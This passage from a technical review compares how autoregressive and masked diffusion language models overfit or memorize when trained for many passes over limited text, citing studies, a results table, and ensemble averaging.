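Later studies located the minimum. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, 2026) varied the amount of web text and model size. Chai and Xiong (*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, 2026) compared models of different sizes trained on the same text. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, 2025) trained 100 autoregressive and 100 masked diffusion models. Vicentino (*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, 2026) compared one model of each type on short children's stories.

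| Study | Type and size of model | Tokens of unique text | Passes at the lowest held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Autoregressive, 85 million parameters | 10 to 100 million | 14, falling to 9 with more text |
| Yang and colleagues | Autoregressive, 11 to 680 million | 100 million | 21, falling to 6 in larger models |
| Chai and Xiong | Autoregressive, 127 million to 2 billion | Same for all sizes | About 15, falling to 4 in larger models |
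| Prabhudesai and colleagues | Autoregressive, various sizes | 100 million | 50 |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | Masked diffusion, various sizes | 100 million | 500, with no sign of overfitting |
| Vicentino | Autoregressive, 124 million | 50 million | About 4.6 |
| Vicentino | Masked diffusion, 163 million | 50 million | Still improving at about 6.6 |

The figures of 9 and 50 passes for 100 million tokens come from different methods. Yang and colleagues looked for the minimum loss within single runs, with a constant learning rate and no weight decay. Prabhudesai and colleagues compared the final losses of runs of different lengths, used weight decay, and lowered the learning rate over each run. Weight decay and the falling learning rate could both delay overfitting. Vicentino's comparison is weaker evidence because it uses a single random seed and models of unequal size.

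Larger autoregressive models reached their lowest held-out loss in fewer passes over the data, just as larger image models start copying sooner. The effect of more data was close to the linear law but slightly weaker. In Yang and colleagues' runs, ten times as much text raised the best number of steps about sevenfold, so the best number of passes fell slowly. They measured when held-out loss was lowest, not when copying began, so the two results are not directly comparable.

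Diffusion text models do eventually overfit. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained some for up to 1,000 passes over their training text. Held-out loss rose when the text was scarce enough and the model large enough. The rise began later with more text and earlier with larger models. These and the text8 results suggest that Prabhudesai and colleagues saw no overfitting because they stopped training too soon for the amount of text they used.

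### Why diffusion models can reuse text for longer

Masked diffusion started more slowly than autoregressive training in Prabhudesai and colleagues' experiments with 100 million tokens, with a held-out loss of 10.65 after one pass, against 7.07. After hundreds of passes it reached 3.55, while the best autoregressive model reached 3.71. The true gap may be larger, because the diffusion loss is an upper limit on the quantity that the autoregressive loss measures exactly. But Ni and colleagues estimate that diffusion models need over 100 times as much training computation as autoregressive models to reach their best performance.

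Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute the advantage to the many orders in which a diffusion model learns to fill in a text. To test this, they trained autoregressive models on the usual order plus up to 15 random ones. Each increase in the number of orders lowered the held-out loss and delayed overfitting, and with 16 orders the loss came close to that of diffusion. Similarly, Urfin and colleagues found that training on more noise patterns per image lowered the best held-out loss.

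*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) instead attributes diffusion models' advantage mainly to the random removal of input tokens. It reports that autoregressive models with dropout and weight decay can match or exceed diffusion models. Prabhudesai and colleagues had found no benefit from masking tokens or dropping attention weights in autoregressive models, and Ni and colleagues found that masking and dropout helped but didn't close the gap. These tests used different models, amounts of text and settings, so the dispute remains open. The size of the advantage may depend on how carefully researchers regularize the autoregressive model.

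Mixing the two kinds of training changes the outcome gradually. In *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), models that trained mostly on next-token prediction overfitted during 128 passes over the data, and a larger share of masked diffusion prevented this. With four passes, no mixture overfitted.

### What next-token training leaves undetermined

A model that minimizes the autoregressive training loss also copies its training data, but this loss determines much less of the model's behaviour than the diffusion loss does. Suppose the training set is "the cat sat" and "the dog ran". To reach the lowest training loss, a model must give "cat" and "dog" equal probability after "the", and be certain that "sat" follows "the cat". If it generates text from an empty prompt, it will recite one of the two texts. But its predictions after "a cat" don't affect the training loss, because no training text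 starts that way.

A short opening is somewhat like an image with heavy noise, since many training texts share it and the best prediction averages over them. A long opening usually identifies a single training text, much as an image with light noise identifies a single training image. However, the diffusion loss determines the best output for every noisy image, while next-token training determines the best prediction only for exact openings of training texts, and new text soon stops matching any of them.

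Masked diffusion falls in between. Ni and colleagues note that a text of L tokens has L prefixes but 2^L possible maskings. A 256-character text8 sequence has 256 prefixes and about 10⁷⁷ maskings. Masked training therefore offers far more prediction tasks per text, but it too leaves the model's output undetermined when no training text has the visible tokens in those positions.

An autoregressive model could therefore fit its training text perfectly and still predict new text well, as a classifier can with images. The rise in held-out loss shows that models trained for many passes usually do not. Overconfidence causes part of the rise. Ni and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters for 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens and tested it on multiple-choice questions. After the held-out loss began to rise, the model gave lower probabilities to both right and wrong answers, but the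 gap between them kept widening, so it could get better at choosing answers even as its held-out loss got worse.

### Reciting a passage while improving on new text

A language model can also memorize particular passages while its held-out loss is still falling. If it gives each correct next token in a memorized 50-token passage a probability of 99%, it will reproduce the whole passage about 61% of the time when prompted with the words just before it. Memorizing the passage barely raises the held-out loss, because held-out text rarely contains those words, and the model can keep learning grammar and facts from the rest of its data.

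Van den Burg and Williams describe an experiment that supports this. Carlini and colleagues (2019) inserted made-up secrets, such as a sentence ending in an identity number, into a model's training text. They then tested whether the model gave the inserted number a higher probability than similar numbers that were not in the text. The difference peaked at about the time the test loss began to rise, so the model must have learned the secret while it was still improving on new text.

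Text models, like image models, memorize more when training examples are repeated, and memorizing a few examples barely changes their held-out loss. The usual direct test for an autoregressive model is to give it the start of a training passage and check whether it continues the passage word for word. Diffusion language models don't generate text in a fixed direction, so *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends this test by masking any part of a passage and checking whether the model restores it.

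### What is shared and what belongs to diffusion

Image diffusion, masked text diffusion and autoregressive models all improve on new data before they overfit. With more data, overfitting starts after more training steps, while larger models overfit sooner. Dependence on single training examples is more widespread, since it also appears in VAEs and can begin before held-out loss starts to rise. In GANs, FID also improves and then worsens, but the failure starts in the discriminator.

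A diffusion model with Gaussian noise that fits its training data perfectly must copy its training images and perform badly on new ones at low noise. A perfect fit guarantees copying in an autoregressive model only when the model starts without a prompt, and it doesn't necessarily make the model perform badly on new data.

Averaging several models offers a way to test this difference. Yang and colleagues trained autoregressive models on the same text from different random starts and averaged their outputs before predicting each token. This reduced the late rise in held-out loss and moved the best stopping point later. In their simplified theory, the error of an average of E models is

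shared error + (error of one model − shared error) / E

so averaging four models removes three quarters of the part that differs between them. Four models also had a held-out loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width, for about the same training cost.

Averaging should help much less with diffusion models that have trained long enough to copy. If the models had all learned the empirical score of the same images, they would be identical regardless of their random starts, and their average would copy too. If averaging still reduced held-out loss well after τ_mem, part of the models' error would come from differences between their training runs rather than from the empirical score.
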